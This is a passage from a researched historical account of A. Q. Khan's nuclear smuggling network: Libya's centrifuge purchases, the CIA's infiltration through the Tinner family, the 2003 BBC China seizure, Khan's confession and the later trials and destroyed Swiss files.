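Libya was also short of uranium gas. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride from the network and received about two, in three cylinders that arrived in September 2000 and February 2001. Tahir said Khan had told him the uranium was flown from Pakistan. The IAEA established the route but could not confirm where the gas had come from. The Malaysian police called it enriched uranium, which would have been a much more serious sale. Laboratory tests reported in the IAEA's August 2004 report showed that it was natural uranium and depleted uranium,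 which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

Libya also could not produce more uranium hexafluoride gas itself. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. In the 1980s it bought a modular processing plant from a Japanese company, but the plant came without instructions and without the equipment for making the gas. In 1982 Libya asked the IAEA for help producing uranium fluorides. The agency did not give that help, but three years later it provided a small training project in the chemistry. Most of the ore concentrate was still in drums in the desert at Sabha when inspectors counted them.

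Libya had full sets of P-1 and P-2 drawings on disk, along with instruction manuals. Foreign experts had trained its staff in welding, power systems, quality control and other skills at sites on several continents. But Libya said none of them had given practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. Libyan engineers would have to acquire that tacit knowledge later, perhaps with the continuing technical help the network had promised.

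### The weapon documents

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on how to design a nuclear weapon, manufacture its components and assemble it. Some were handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Albright and Hinderstein concluded that the note-takers worked for A. Q. Khan because the notes included gibes about Munir Khan's rival program. The two analysts think the documents came from the help China gave Pakistan in the early 1980s. The warhead appears to have been too large for Libya's Scud missiles, though an aircraft could have dropped it.

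Libya said that it never used the documents or checked whether they were credible. In May 2004 the IAEA found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Its inspectors later visited universities, military workshops and missile-related sites. They found no sign of weapons work and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components. The agency judged Libya's denial "not inconsistent" with its findings. The inspectors' observations of Libyan industry support the denial better than Libya's word does, since Libya had also concealed its early dealings with Khan. Libyan officials may have seen no need to hurry, since they could not expect to have any HEU for years.

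Libyan officials told investigators that they had bought the blueprints, apparently for more than $50 million, according to a press summary by OODA Loop (2004). The reported price makes the neglect of the blueprints harder to understand.

### What Libya paid

American officials said in March 2004 that Libya had paid the network at least $100 million, as Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004) reported. Other accounts go as high as $200 million. Tahir reportedly told German investigators that he had handled $85 million from Libya. His figures need caution, because German judges threw out his testimony about payments to another middleman, according to BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?*

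The totals may differ partly because some include only what Libya had already paid, while others include the price or value of everything it ordered. A South African official valued Tradefin's system at about $33 million. Wisser said Meyer received 38 million rand for it, or about $6 million. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report contains no total.

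The American figure of at least $100 million deserves the most weight, because Libya had just handed its equipment and papers to the United States. That figure doesn't rule out the higher estimate. But if the total was close to $100 million and the blueprints cost more than $50 million, Libya spent over half the total on documents it says it never studied. Either the blueprints cost less than reported or the total was higher.

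### Was Libya five years from a working plant?

Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years and produced significant amounts of HEU, if it had continued and nobody had exposed the network. Matuq, the head of the program, and Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from being able to build a weapon. Both had reasons to make the program sound formidable. Matuq had run it, and Saif al-Islam had helped to negotiate its surrender, which would look like a larger concession if the program had been serious. Other officials told her it had not been much of a program, and she considers the five-year estimate clearly unrealistic.

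*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes Libyan scientists who often did not come to work. The government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. Telephones and photocopiers did not work, and nobody knew how to repair broken laboratory equipment. Staff left some new equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady power supply would damage it. At the Soviet-built research reactor, sand clogged the cooling pipes.

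Some of these problems may date from long before 2003, so they don't show how well Libya could have run a plant by then. The P-1 work is better evidence, because six years after receiving 20 assembled machines, Libya had tested a few individually and had not completed even a nine-machine cascade. The unopened P-2 boxes are weaker evidence of incompetence, because Libya had no rotors for the machines.

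Albright and Hinderstein's estimate depended on continued parts and help from the network. By late 2003 the network had supplied no P-2 rotors and only about a tenth of the uranium gas. Even with everything in place, Libya would have had to learn to keep thousands of machines running. Iran, with more capable engineers, still had trouble doing this twenty years after its first purchase. Four or five years might have been enough to deliver and assemble the Libyan plant, but making it work reliably would probably have taken longer.

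## How the network was exposed, 1990–2004

When P-2 parts began reaching Libya in large quantities in December 2002, the CIA and MI6 had known about the deal for about two years. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the site of Iran's enrichment plant that August, and IAEA inspectors would soon find evidence there that Iran had received foreign help. These discoveries were not connected until the autumn of 2003.

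### Suspicions in the 1990s

By the early 1990s Western intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges, but Albright and Hinderstein write that governments did little to stop it. Iran had not yet made its largest known purchases, the 500 P-1s and the P-2 drawings. Unlike Pakistan, Iran had accepted safeguards, so a warning to the IAEA might at least have led inspectors to ask about centrifuges.

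In the mid-1990s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq discovered Khan's 1990 offer to Saddam Hussein's government. Albright and Hinderstein count this among the many hints that the United States and its allies failed to act on.

In *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a Carnegie Council talk about his book on Khan, the journalist Gordon Corera put much of the blame on European intelligence services. Most of the middlemen were European, and the authorities had known about them since they began supplying Pakistan. Intelligence services listened to their phone calls and read their order books. One businessman told Corera he knew somebody was watching every deal he did with Khan. Corera thinks the services should have noticed that the men were no longer supplying only Pakistan. That would have been hard to see from an order book, since parts for Iran could come from the same firms as parts for Kahuta and also pass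 through Dubai. Corera also thinks intelligence agencies lost track of Khan in the 1990s, just as his sales were growing.

### The CIA's front companies

James Lawler, a CIA officer, began running operations against weapons proliferation in Europe in the mid-1990s. His teams set up front companies that looked like ordinary suppliers and waited for buyers to approach them, according to The Tribune's *I'm going to kill that son of a bitch*. This let the CIA map the network from within. According to a podcast on Audioboom, the fronts took over key parts of the network, and Lawler briefed President George W. Bush on the operation in the spring of 2001.

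Lawler later led the CIA's team against Khan and received an agency award for his career in 2007, according to the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas. He is describing his own success, and it is unclear what his companies sold to the network or how much of the network they reached. But other accounts support his dates. Albright and Hinderstein write that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and Corera says that from about that time the CIA and MI6 had a reasonably good idea of Khan's deal with Libya.

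### When did the Tinners start working for the CIA?

The best-known informants were a Swiss family, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. Friedrich, a specialist in vacuum technology, had dealt with Khan since the 1970s. Urs was the consultant who oversaw production at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, and Marco handled the family's accounts.

There is little doubt that they worked for the CIA. In February 2010 a Swiss Federal Court ruling confirmed that the brothers had done so, according to a radio report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010). In the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the judgment that ended the family's criminal case, Swiss judges found that all three had agreed to carry on their business as informants for the Americans. But accounts of when this began differ by up to four years:

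- **1999:** a book that DefenceTalk summarized says the CIA recruited Urs that year, and his father and brother later.
- **2000:** the New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA recruited Urs in this year and that he eventually persuaded the other two to join him, according to AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*.
- **2003:** Friedrich told the court that he alone had made the first contact and had brought in his sons afterwards. His answers suggested that this happened in 2003.

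In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz report from the courtroom that the Tinner family signed a contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, on 18 June 2003. Under the contract, American agents delivered $1 million in cash. Friedrich said the CIA also paid them a daily rate and fees, and bought goods that they had made for Khan's network and could no longer sell. Marco complained that the CIA had never fully paid for a batch of valves.

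The network had paid the Tinners far more. Tahir, Khan's chief organizer, sent the family and its companies 22.5 million Swiss francs between 1996 and October 2002, though the family passed at least 9 million francs of its income on to suppliers. By 2003 the Tinners were having trouble getting money from Tahir. The judges concluded that they had helped the CIA mainly for money and because they feared the consequences of refusing.

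The family could have started before the contract, because an informant can work for years without one. Friedrich's testimony is also weak evidence for a 2003 start. He gave it as part of a plea bargain in which the family admitted to crimes up to the date of the contract, so an earlier start would have complicated the deal for everyone. But the earlier dates come from journalists' accounts, and the Swiss government destroyed the files that documented the family's work for the CIA.

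Urs told German investigators that he learned the centrifuges were for Libya only shortly before the seizure in October 2003. If that is true, he could have told the CIA about the network in 2000, but not that Libya was a customer. He had good reason to play down what he knew, because helping Libya was the crime they were investigating. But his statement fits his later claim, reported by Swissinfo, that he warned the CIA in 2003 that Libya was about to receive equipment for making a bomb.

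The date of Urs's recruitment matters because SCOPE shipped its parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. If the CIA recruited him by 2000, it had an informant in the factory throughout production. If it recruited him in June 2003, three of the four consignments had probably already left. Urs habitually took back drawings, and he removed a hard disk when he left in October 2003. He could have been hiding evidence from the factory's staff, collecting it for the CIA, or both.

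### Natanz and the uranium traces

Iran's program became public in August 2002, when an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. It is still disputed whether the group learned of the site from its own supporters in Iran or from a foreign intelligence service.

Inspectors did not get inside Iran's Natanz site until February 2003. According to Corera, Iran had claimed the site was for research on desertification. The inspectors walked past a single centrifuge in a glass box and into a hall where a cascade was already set up. They also saw a much larger hall with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Olli Heinonen, a senior inspector, asked his escort how Iran had managed this, and the man said it had used information from the internet. Heinonen did not believe him. A British colleague who had once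 worked for Urenco recognized the design.

A familiar design pointed to Khan, but it didn't show whether Iran had bought machines or only drawings. Inspectors also used environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the enrichment of each uranium particle found in the dust. Particles too small to see can reveal that highly enriched uranium has been in a room or on a machine, even if the owner has since removed it.

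Samples from Natanz in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never made. Inspectors also wanted to sample the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where Iran had moved its centrifuge research in 1995. Iran refused in June and allowed the sampling in August, after extensively altering the building, but the samples still contained enriched uranium.

Iran said the particles came from imported parts, and in August it acknowledged that a foreign intermediary had supplied its first drawings in 1987. The samples helped establish that Iran had a supplier, but inspectors could not identify the supplier from the particles without something to compare them with. The particles were not compared with parts from abroad until 2005, after Khan had confessed.

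On 12 September 2003 the IAEA's governing board asked all countries to help resolve questions about Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein read "all countries" as a diplomatic way of referring to Pakistan. They stress that this pressure on Pakistan arose independently of the Libyan case.

### Five containers at Taranto

That same month, CIA director George Tenet met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in a New York hotel and confronted him with details of Khan's sales. Lawler says Musharraf promised to kill Khan, but Musharraf left him free for another four months.

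The BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, had loaded containers in Dubai and passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Tripoli. On 4 October 2003 it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy. Salisbury writes in his RUSI article that American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks took five of them to a guarded warehouse nearby.

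The containers held wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police published a list of nine types of aluminium part, totalling 25,442 pieces. Three of the types had exactly 2,208 pieces each, so the shipment was probably meant for 2,208 centrifuges, about a fifth of Libya's order. By the rule of thumb for P-2s, these could have produced enough HEU for about two bombs a year if Libya had completed and run them, but it still had no rotors.

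The search of the BBC China missed at least one container, which held centrifuge parts made in Turkey. The parts reached Libya in March 2004, after it had renounced its program, and Libya handed them over. Tahir told the Malaysian police about a Turkish consignment on the ship, and they found it "surprising" that nobody had stopped it. The police used the episode to cast doubt on the whole operation, perhaps because Malaysia was getting most of the publicity.

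A simpler explanation is that the officials at Taranto were working from a list of container numbers, so they would have missed anything their sources had not told them about. All the parts on the Malaysian police's list came from the factory where Urs Tinner worked. This fits his claim to have given the warning but doesn't prove it, because the CIA could also have learned about the shipment from intercepted calls or through a front company. The judges in his case left open whether the family had helped to expose Libya's program.

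Tahir also said that two weeks after the seizure he sent Libya another Turkish shipment, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, and that it arrived without trouble. Either the CIA and MI6 did not know about it, or they decided not to reveal how closely they were watching. They were certainly keeping the seizure quiet, and did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November, more than five weeks after it.

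Albright and Hinderstein treat the seizure as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States had launched that year to help countries stop weapons-related shipments. They also think news of the seizure came out too early, because members of the network realized they had been discovered and some apparently destroyed evidence.

### What Libya handed over

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Most people had not known it had an active nuclear program. The next day a Libyan delegation told the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, that the country had worked on enriching uranium for more than ten years.

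CIA and MI6 officers had already made two secret visits to Libyan sites that autumn and winter. Corera's sources described tense negotiations in which the visitors thought the Libyans were hiding things, and the Libyans feared that the United States and Britain would collect all the information they could, then refuse a deal and invade. The CIA and MI6 also had to question the Libyans, who were Khan's customers, without alerting his associates.

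On 22 January 2004 American military aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents from Libya to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. More than 1,000 further centrifuge and missile parts followed in March. Libya also named its suppliers and handed over its centrifuge drawings and weapon documents. Some of the equipment later went from the United States to Urenco's German branch, where an expert examined it for prosecutors and found that the planned enrichment plant followed Urenco's design principles. Khan had left Amsterdam nearly three decades earlier.

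Libya's evidence was much harder for Pakistan to dismiss than intelligence reports, because Libyan officials had met Khan repeatedly and could say what he had sold them. The seized parts came from Malaysia and did not by themselves connect Khan, the Pakistani state's chief centrifuge scientist, to Libya. In January 2004 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, called Musharraf and told him the United States would publish what it knew within weeks. By early February Khan was in custody.

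### Did the seizure change Libya's mind?

Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court said without qualification that the seizure prompted Libya to give up its program. That is a reasonable idea, since Libya renounced the program 11 weeks after losing the cargo, having pursued it in secret for decades, though the judges were trying a Swiss family and had little reason to examine Libya's motives. They also dated the seizure to 3 October, a day too early.

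However, the talks had begun before the BBC China sailed. Gaddafi's envoys contacted the United States and Britain in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, to say Libya was willing to discuss dismantling its program. Martin Indyk, a diplomat under President Clinton, wrote in 2004 that Libya had offered in secret talks as early as 1999 to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions, and by 2003 he may also have feared an invasion. Corera says Libya acted "for its own reasons" and calls its decision a lucky break for the CIA and MI6.

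Libya's purchases are hard to reconcile with this. It ordered its first P-2s in 2000, after the offer that Indyk describes, and accepted weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002. SCOPE sent its last consignment to Dubai in August 2003, five months after Gaddafi's envoys made contact, so talks alone had not stopped the deliveries. Libya may have kept buying to have more to trade away, or because Gaddafi had not yet decided.

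The date of the first secret visit would help settle the question. Corera puts it in September, which would mean Libya opened some of its sites before it lost the cargo. Other accounts put it in October, after the seizure. If they are right, Libya let the visitors in only when it knew the Americans had its centrifuge parts.

Salisbury's explanation fits the evidence best. He thinks the seizure strengthened negotiations that were already under way by showing Gaddafi how much the United States and Britain knew and leaving him less room to bargain. Without the seizure, Libya might still have given up its chemical weapons and older nuclear equipment, but it would have been much more tempted to hide the centrifuge order. The seizure also let the two governments prove what they knew without exposing their informants.

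### Should the CIA have moved earlier?

Tenet defended the long wait. In a speech in February 2004, he said several years of spying had revealed the network's front companies, finances and factories on three continents. In his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), he argued that acting on the first scrap of intelligence would have removed only the top of the network and allowed it to grow back. A CIA spokesman told AFP in 2008 that breaking up the network was "a genuine and very significant intelligence success".

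The agencies waited partly because it was hard to act. Corera describes a vigorous debate among American and British officials, who considered blowing up factories in Malaysia but rejected the idea. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and its government protected him. After 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, and from 2002 it was preoccupied with Iraq. The agencies also had to persuade other governments to trust their intelligence, and they had to stop businessmen in many countries at about the same time.

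Albright and Hinderstein accept that the operation eventually succeeded, but blame the United States for too often putting other priorities first in the 1980s and 1990s. The Arms Control Association similarly complained that American intelligence had tracked Khan for more than two decades while governments made little attempt to break up his network. Tenet reportedly described Khan as "at least as dangerous as Osama bin Laden", which makes the delay harder to defend.

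These critics and Tenet are mostly talking about different periods. His argument for patience applies from about 2000, when the CIA had informants and was learning from them. It does not explain why governments did so little in the early 1990s, when they suspected sales to Iran but had no operation inside the network to protect. Iran received its 500 machines and its P-2 drawings after those suspicions arose.

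Waiting after 2000 also let the network make more deliveries. From September 2000 Libya received its uranium gas, the weapon documents and most of its P-2 parts, and North Korea reportedly received its sample centrifuges around the start of this period. The United States recovered most of Libya's equipment, and the Tinners reportedly helped the CIA sabotage some goods bound for Libya and Iran. The Swiss court could not confirm the sabotage because the files were gone.

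Information was much harder to recover. Corera says members of the network began copying centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002, and nobody knows how many copies they made. According to Tahir, Urs Tinner had digitized drawings for Khan, and Libya received a set of the disks. If the CIA had recruited Urs by then, one of its informants helped make the designs easier to copy. An earlier raid might have prevented this, though it might also have left other factories and middlemen in business.

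The agencies therefore had good reason to wait in 2000 and 2001, when they were still learning who belonged to the network. They had less reason once parts started leaving Malaysia in December 2002. An earlier consignment would have given them much the same physical evidence as the fourth, if they knew enough to seize it. But the inaction of the early 1990s probably did more lasting damage than the wait after 2000, because Iran kept and developed what it bought, while Libya gave up its equipment.

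### Sixteen years from sale to seizure

Iran's prime minister approved the purchase of centrifuge technology on 5 March 1987. The opposition group revealed Natanz 15 years and 5 months after that approval, and the officials at Taranto seized the containers 16 years and 7 months after it. Western intelligence agencies seem not to have suspected the sales for the first four or five years. For most of the 1990s they had suspicions but took little action. Then the CIA and MI6 watched the network from inside for at least three years.

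| Who knew | When | What they reported or found | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frits Veerman, Khan's colleague at FDO | 1975–1977 | Khan's suspicious interest in secret centrifuge work | His employers and the Dutch security service did not stop Khan |
| Western intelligence agencies | Early 1990s | Signs of Pakistani help to Iran | Little |
| IAEA inspectors in Iraq | Mid-1990s | Khan's 1990 offer of centrifuges and weapon designs | No effective action against Khan |
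| CIA and MI6 | From about 2000 | Khan's deal with Libya | They watched the network until 2003 |
| The Tinner family | From 1999, 2000 or 2003 | Details of the network; Urs says he warned of the Libyan shipment | The CIA paid them and may have used the warning at Taranto |
| National Council of Resistance of Iran | August 2002 | The secret site at Natanz | IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 |
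| IAEA inspectors in Iran | February–August 2003 | A Urenco-type design and traces of HEU | The IAEA's board asked all countries for help in September |
| American and Italian officials | October 2003 | 25,442 centrifuge parts on the BBC China | The United States and Britain used them as evidence in talks with Libya |
| Libya | From December 2003 | Its suppliers, drawings, equipment and weapon documents | The United States pressed Musharraf, and Pakistan detained Khan |

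## Confession, trials and surviving files after 2004

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television to spreading nuclear technology abroad. He blamed his own "errors of judgment" and said no government official had ever authorized what he did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator*. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

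### Pardon, house arrest and retraction

Musharraf had promised to punish anyone who leaked nuclear secrets, but after the pardon he called Khan his hero and the nation's. The Pakistani magazine Newsline (2004) reported that the pardon calmed public protests and avoided a trial that could have damaged Musharraf politically. In court, Khan might also have named officials who had helped him.

Pakistan confined Khan to his villa in Islamabad and refused to let the IAEA or any foreign government question him directly. Foreign investigators got only what Pakistani officials chose to pass on, which even George W. Bush thought was very little. In December 2025 the National Security Archive published transcripts of Bush's conversations with Vladimir Putin, obtained through a lawsuit. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (16 September 2005), Bush tells Putin that he keeps reminding Musharraf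 that he wants to know what Khan and his associates have said. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush says. Pakistan soon declared the case closed, which Mishra (2006) complained about in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*.

Khan took back his confession in 2008, after Musharraf's allies had lost power. Gulf News' *Pakistan scientist Khan says nuclear confession was forced* quotes him as saying that the confession "was handed into my hand". He said friends had persuaded him that taking the blame was in the national interest. He also said the government had broken a promise to leave him free. In June he said he had merely introduced Iran and Libya to Western businesses, according to The Financial Express' *Disgraced Pakistan atomic scientist AQ Khan recants* (2008). That claim is hard to reconcile with the used centrifuges that Libya received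 from Pakistan.

In February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a "free citizen" after finding that the smuggling charges could not be proved, according to Arms Control Today's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest*. Gul (2009), in *Pakistan frees nuclear scientist AQ Khan*, described the ruling as the product of a deal with the government, which kept some security restrictions on him. A month before the ruling, the United States had imposed financial sanctions on Khan, 12 other people and three companies. Pakistan continued to refuse to let outsiders question him, and he died on 10 October 2021. On the fifth anniversary of his death, the state broadcaster Radio Pakistan credited him with making the country's defence "invincible" in *Death anniversary of nuclear scientist Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan today* (2026).

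### Did Khan act alone?

Musharraf blamed greed, and Khan had become rich for a government scientist. The Washington Times (2004) valued his four Islamabad houses at about $2.8 million and reported that he also owned an expensive hotel in Mali and a Caspian villa. He also had unusual freedom. Pakistani governments had let him make his own secret purchases since the 1970s, and because his organization was good at hiding imports from foreign governments, it could probably hide exports from its own. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that the Pakistani government "was not directing this network" but warned that investigators had not established how much officials knew, according to Dawn.

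Musharraf gave conflicting accounts of when he first heard suspicions about Khan's exports. In February 2004 he said it was in February 2000, according to Arms Control Today's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. But in his memoir he wrote that he had questioned Khan in 1999 about reports that North Korean experts were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at KRL. He also wrote that he had ordered a raid on a charter plane bound for North Korea, which found nothing because somebody had warned Khan's people. If that story is true, Khan had a helper among the officials who were supposed to be watching him. Whichever date is right, Musharraf waited about four years before detaining Khan.

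Khan gave a different account of the flights in an interview in CBS News' *Khan*, published in July 2008. He said that used P-1 centrifuges had left for North Korea in 2000 on a North Korean plane, that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading, and that Musharraf must have agreed. Musharraf's spokesman called this "all lies". Khan then confused matters by telling a Pakistani television channel that Musharraf had already revealed the secret in his memoir, Dawn reported.

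The letter that Khan said he received from the North Korean official Jon Byong Ho in 1998 partly supports both sides. In Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011), an unnamed specialist judged the letter probably genuine because parts of it contradict Khan's later excuses. The letter mentions a Pakistani air force Boeing and includes a request for nuclear documents and components to be sent back on the plane that was delivering missile parts. The letter is the best public evidence that centrifuges were traded for missile technology.

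But the letter also describes bribes to two senior officers, paid partly in diamonds and rubies. North Korea would have had less need to bribe them if they were carrying out government policy. The letter also accuses Pakistan's military intelligence service of trying to kill North Korea's representative in the country. If that is true, part of the military was trying to stop the trade.

James Lawler, the former CIA officer who led the operation against Khan, similarly said in ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025) that Khan had been paying "certain Pakistani generals and leaders", but that this did not make the sales state policy. In the Bush–Putin transcript, Putin says he understands that investigators found uranium of Pakistani origin in Iran's centrifuges, and Bush confirms it. That strengthens the case that the machines came from Pakistan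 but doesn't show who let them leave.

Pakistan's complicity probably varied by customer. Mark Fitzpatrick, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, placed it along a spectrum. In *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, Fitzpatrick (2007) described the sales to Libya as almost entirely private business beyond state control. The network had most of the equipment for Libya made outside Pakistan, where it did not need a general's permission, which supports this view. Fitzpatrick thought the 1990 offer to Iraq was also private, though he had little evidence.

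Khan probably sold to Iran without government approval, though some officials may have helped him. Albright and Rietz think he acted outside government authority, and no public document shows that Pakistan's government ordered the sale. He could have carried the first drawings out in a briefcase, but containers of used centrifuges would have been much harder to remove from a guarded plant unless somebody let them through.

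The Pakistani state is more likely to have been involved in Khan's dealings with North Korea than in those with his other customers. The two governments were already trading missiles, and the shipments apparently depended on official aircraft or clearances. Albright and Rietz write that Khan "exceeded government sanction" there, which implies that the government had approved part of what he did. The bribes suggest that some of the rest was private.

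### Few trials and short sentences

Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people in the network. According to Fitzpatrick, only a few of the roughly 40 whose names were public were in prison by September 2007. The table gives the main outcomes, including that of Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer responsible for the gas-handling system that Tradefin built in South Africa.

| Person and country | Charge | Outcome | Sentence or detention |
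|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan, Pakistan | Never tried | Pardoned in 2004 | House arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Malaysia | None | Held under an internal security law | Four years |
| Henk Slebos, Netherlands | Five breaches of export law | Convicted in 2005 | One year, with eight months suspended, plus fines |
| Gerhard Wisser, South Africa | Supplying nuclear programs in Libya and Pakistan | Pleaded guilty in 2007 | 18 years suspended; mostly house arrest |
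| Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Five breaches of weapons and nuclear energy laws | Pleaded guilty in 2008 | Suspended; mostly house arrest |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Export offences over Libya's plant | Convicted | Five and a half years; served two |
| Friedrich Tinner, Switzerland | Breaking the War Materiel Act | Plea bargain in 2012 | Two years suspended |
| Urs Tinner, Switzerland | Breaking the War Materiel Act | Plea bargain in 2012 | 50 months, already served |
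| Marco Tinner, Switzerland | Breaking the War Materiel Act | Plea bargain in 2012 | 41 months, already served |

Malaysia never prosecuted the managers of SCOPE, the factory that made parts for Libya, and a Turkish case was still unfinished in 2012. Albright and Rietz knew of few people who expected it to lead to a prosecution.

The sentences were light partly because prosecutors mostly had to use export laws. Slebos's latest offence was sending goods to a Pakistani institute without licences (Slijper, 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). Some exports were legal. A Swiss company had government approval to supply enrichment components because the rules banned only complete centrifuges (Wagner, 2025, *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*). Germany's law on weapons of war allowed up to 15 years in prison, but prosecutors could not also try Lerch for treason,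 apparently because of the terms on which Switzerland had extradited him.

The evidence was also scattered across several countries. Potential witnesses against Lerch included Tahir in Malaysia and Wisser in South Africa, according to Arms Control Today. South African prosecutors accepted guilty pleas, and in return Geiges agreed to help investigators and testify in other cases. Expatica (2008) reported that Geiges was gravely ill with cancer.

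The Swiss judges accepted the Tinners' plea bargain reluctantly because they thought the penalties, about a fifth of the maximum, were too low, especially for Friedrich. But the government had destroyed much of the evidence and the United States would not help, so a full trial might have collapsed. Urs and Marco, who had worked for the CIA, spent longer in custody than almost anyone else in the network. Only Tahir, whom Malaysia never charged, was held for about as long.

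A Dutch court first convicted Slebos of illegal exports in 1985, and twenty years later he was back in court for the same kind of trade. His record is a reason to doubt that the Swiss conviction will deter other smugglers, though Albright and Rietz still believe it will.

### How Switzerland destroyed the Tinner files

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of everything police had seized from the Tinners. According to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, the main target was nuclear weapon blueprints the family had obtained through Khan's network. Officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives, by Albright and Rietz's count. The IAEA supervised the work.

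The public learned of this in May 2008, when President Pascal Couchepin said the files had contained detailed plans for an atomic bomb and Switzerland was not allowed to keep them, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*. A diplomat quoted in Arms Control Today's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* doubted this explanation, saying that a country able to protect so many secret bank accounts could "guard a few CDs". He suspected the aim was to hide the Tinners' work for foreign intelligence services. The Swiss government had also blocked an espionage investigation in August 2007, and American officials had been pressing it to treat the family leniently.

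The blueprints posed a real risk, but that does not explain why the cabinet also destroyed the family's accounts and other evidence. The United States had offered to take the files, and the parliamentary committee thought Switzerland should have accepted and separated the weapon designs from the rest. *Affaire Tinner* (DélCdG, 2009), the French version of the committee's report, calls the destruction of all the evidence disproportionate. The cabinet probably wanted to get rid of dangerous plans and avoid a dispute with Washington.

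The Swiss government did not manage to destroy all the files. In December 2008 federal prosecutors reported that they had found copies in their own archive. The 39 folders contained a 2006 police report and copies of documents seized from the Tinners, according to the GPDel's account of its work in 2009. The government wanted to destroy these too. In July 2009 an investigating magistrate had the federal police's offices searched, as the list of documents in the Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner* shows, and the justice ministry then announced that the most dangerous files would be destroyed. Other governments and the IAEA also had copies of some of the evidence, and prosecutors recovered enough to rebuild their case.

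### Designs that nobody can count

In September 2008, the IAEA warned in its final report on Libya's program that much of the sensitive information from the network existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. This included centrifuge designs and, "more disturbing", information on nuclear weapon design. The warning applied to all of the network's customers and to people who had never bought anything from it.

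The IAEA could compare the centrifuge parts in Libya with orders and shipping papers to estimate what was missing, but it had no such check for files. Copying a disk leaves the original unchanged and may leave no record, so investigators who recover one copy cannot tell how many others exist. Members of the network had been putting designs on CDs in Dubai since 2002. "We know that copies were made," Fitzpatrick told the Guardian in *Nuclear bomb blueprints for sale on world black market, experts fear* (2008), and asked what had happened to the others.

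The people most likely to know who still had copies of the designs did not tell investigators. Pakistan kept Khan away from outside investigators. The Tinners told their judges little about the money they had received from the network, and Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that people still suspected the family of keeping secret designs. Even a full confession might not have accounted for every copy, since anybody who received a disk could have copied it without telling the seller. The Swiss cabinet had failed to find every copy inside its own administration, where it had legal authority and help from the police. Nobody had comparable powers over private computers in all the countries where the network worked.

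### New export rules and their effect

Governments responded by trying to close the gaps the network had used. The Proliferation Security Initiative already dealt with shipments in transit. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which for the first time required every country to adopt and enforce export controls. The older suppliers' group's rules covered only its members, but Khan's partners had shipped goods through Dubai and made parts in Malaysia, where the police found that SCOPE had broken no law.

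Fitzpatrick regretted that the resolution did not set a common standard. In 2007 he found that many countries still had no laws on nuclear-related trade, even more had not put controls into practice, and only a handful investigated violations thoroughly and punished them severely. Exporters could therefore reasonably expect not to be caught. He recommended that the IAEA suggest minimum standards and work more closely with companies, which often hear from suspicious buyers before any government learns of them.

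The effect of the new measures is hard to assess. The seizure from the BBC China is the initiative's best-known success, but the officials at Taranto already knew which containers to take. Partner countries can act quickly on such intelligence only if someone provides it.

Bush announced on 11 February 2004 that the network had been broken up. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes a later European intelligence assessment that found remnants still active. By 2007 investigators were confident that the known members had left the business, but Fitzpatrick thought that others had escaped attention and might return to the business. He also found that the remaining black market consisted mostly of individuals selling particular dual-use goods, and that nobody offered a nearly complete enrichment plant as Khan had. The arrests and publicity could explain that change even if the new rules had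 no effect.

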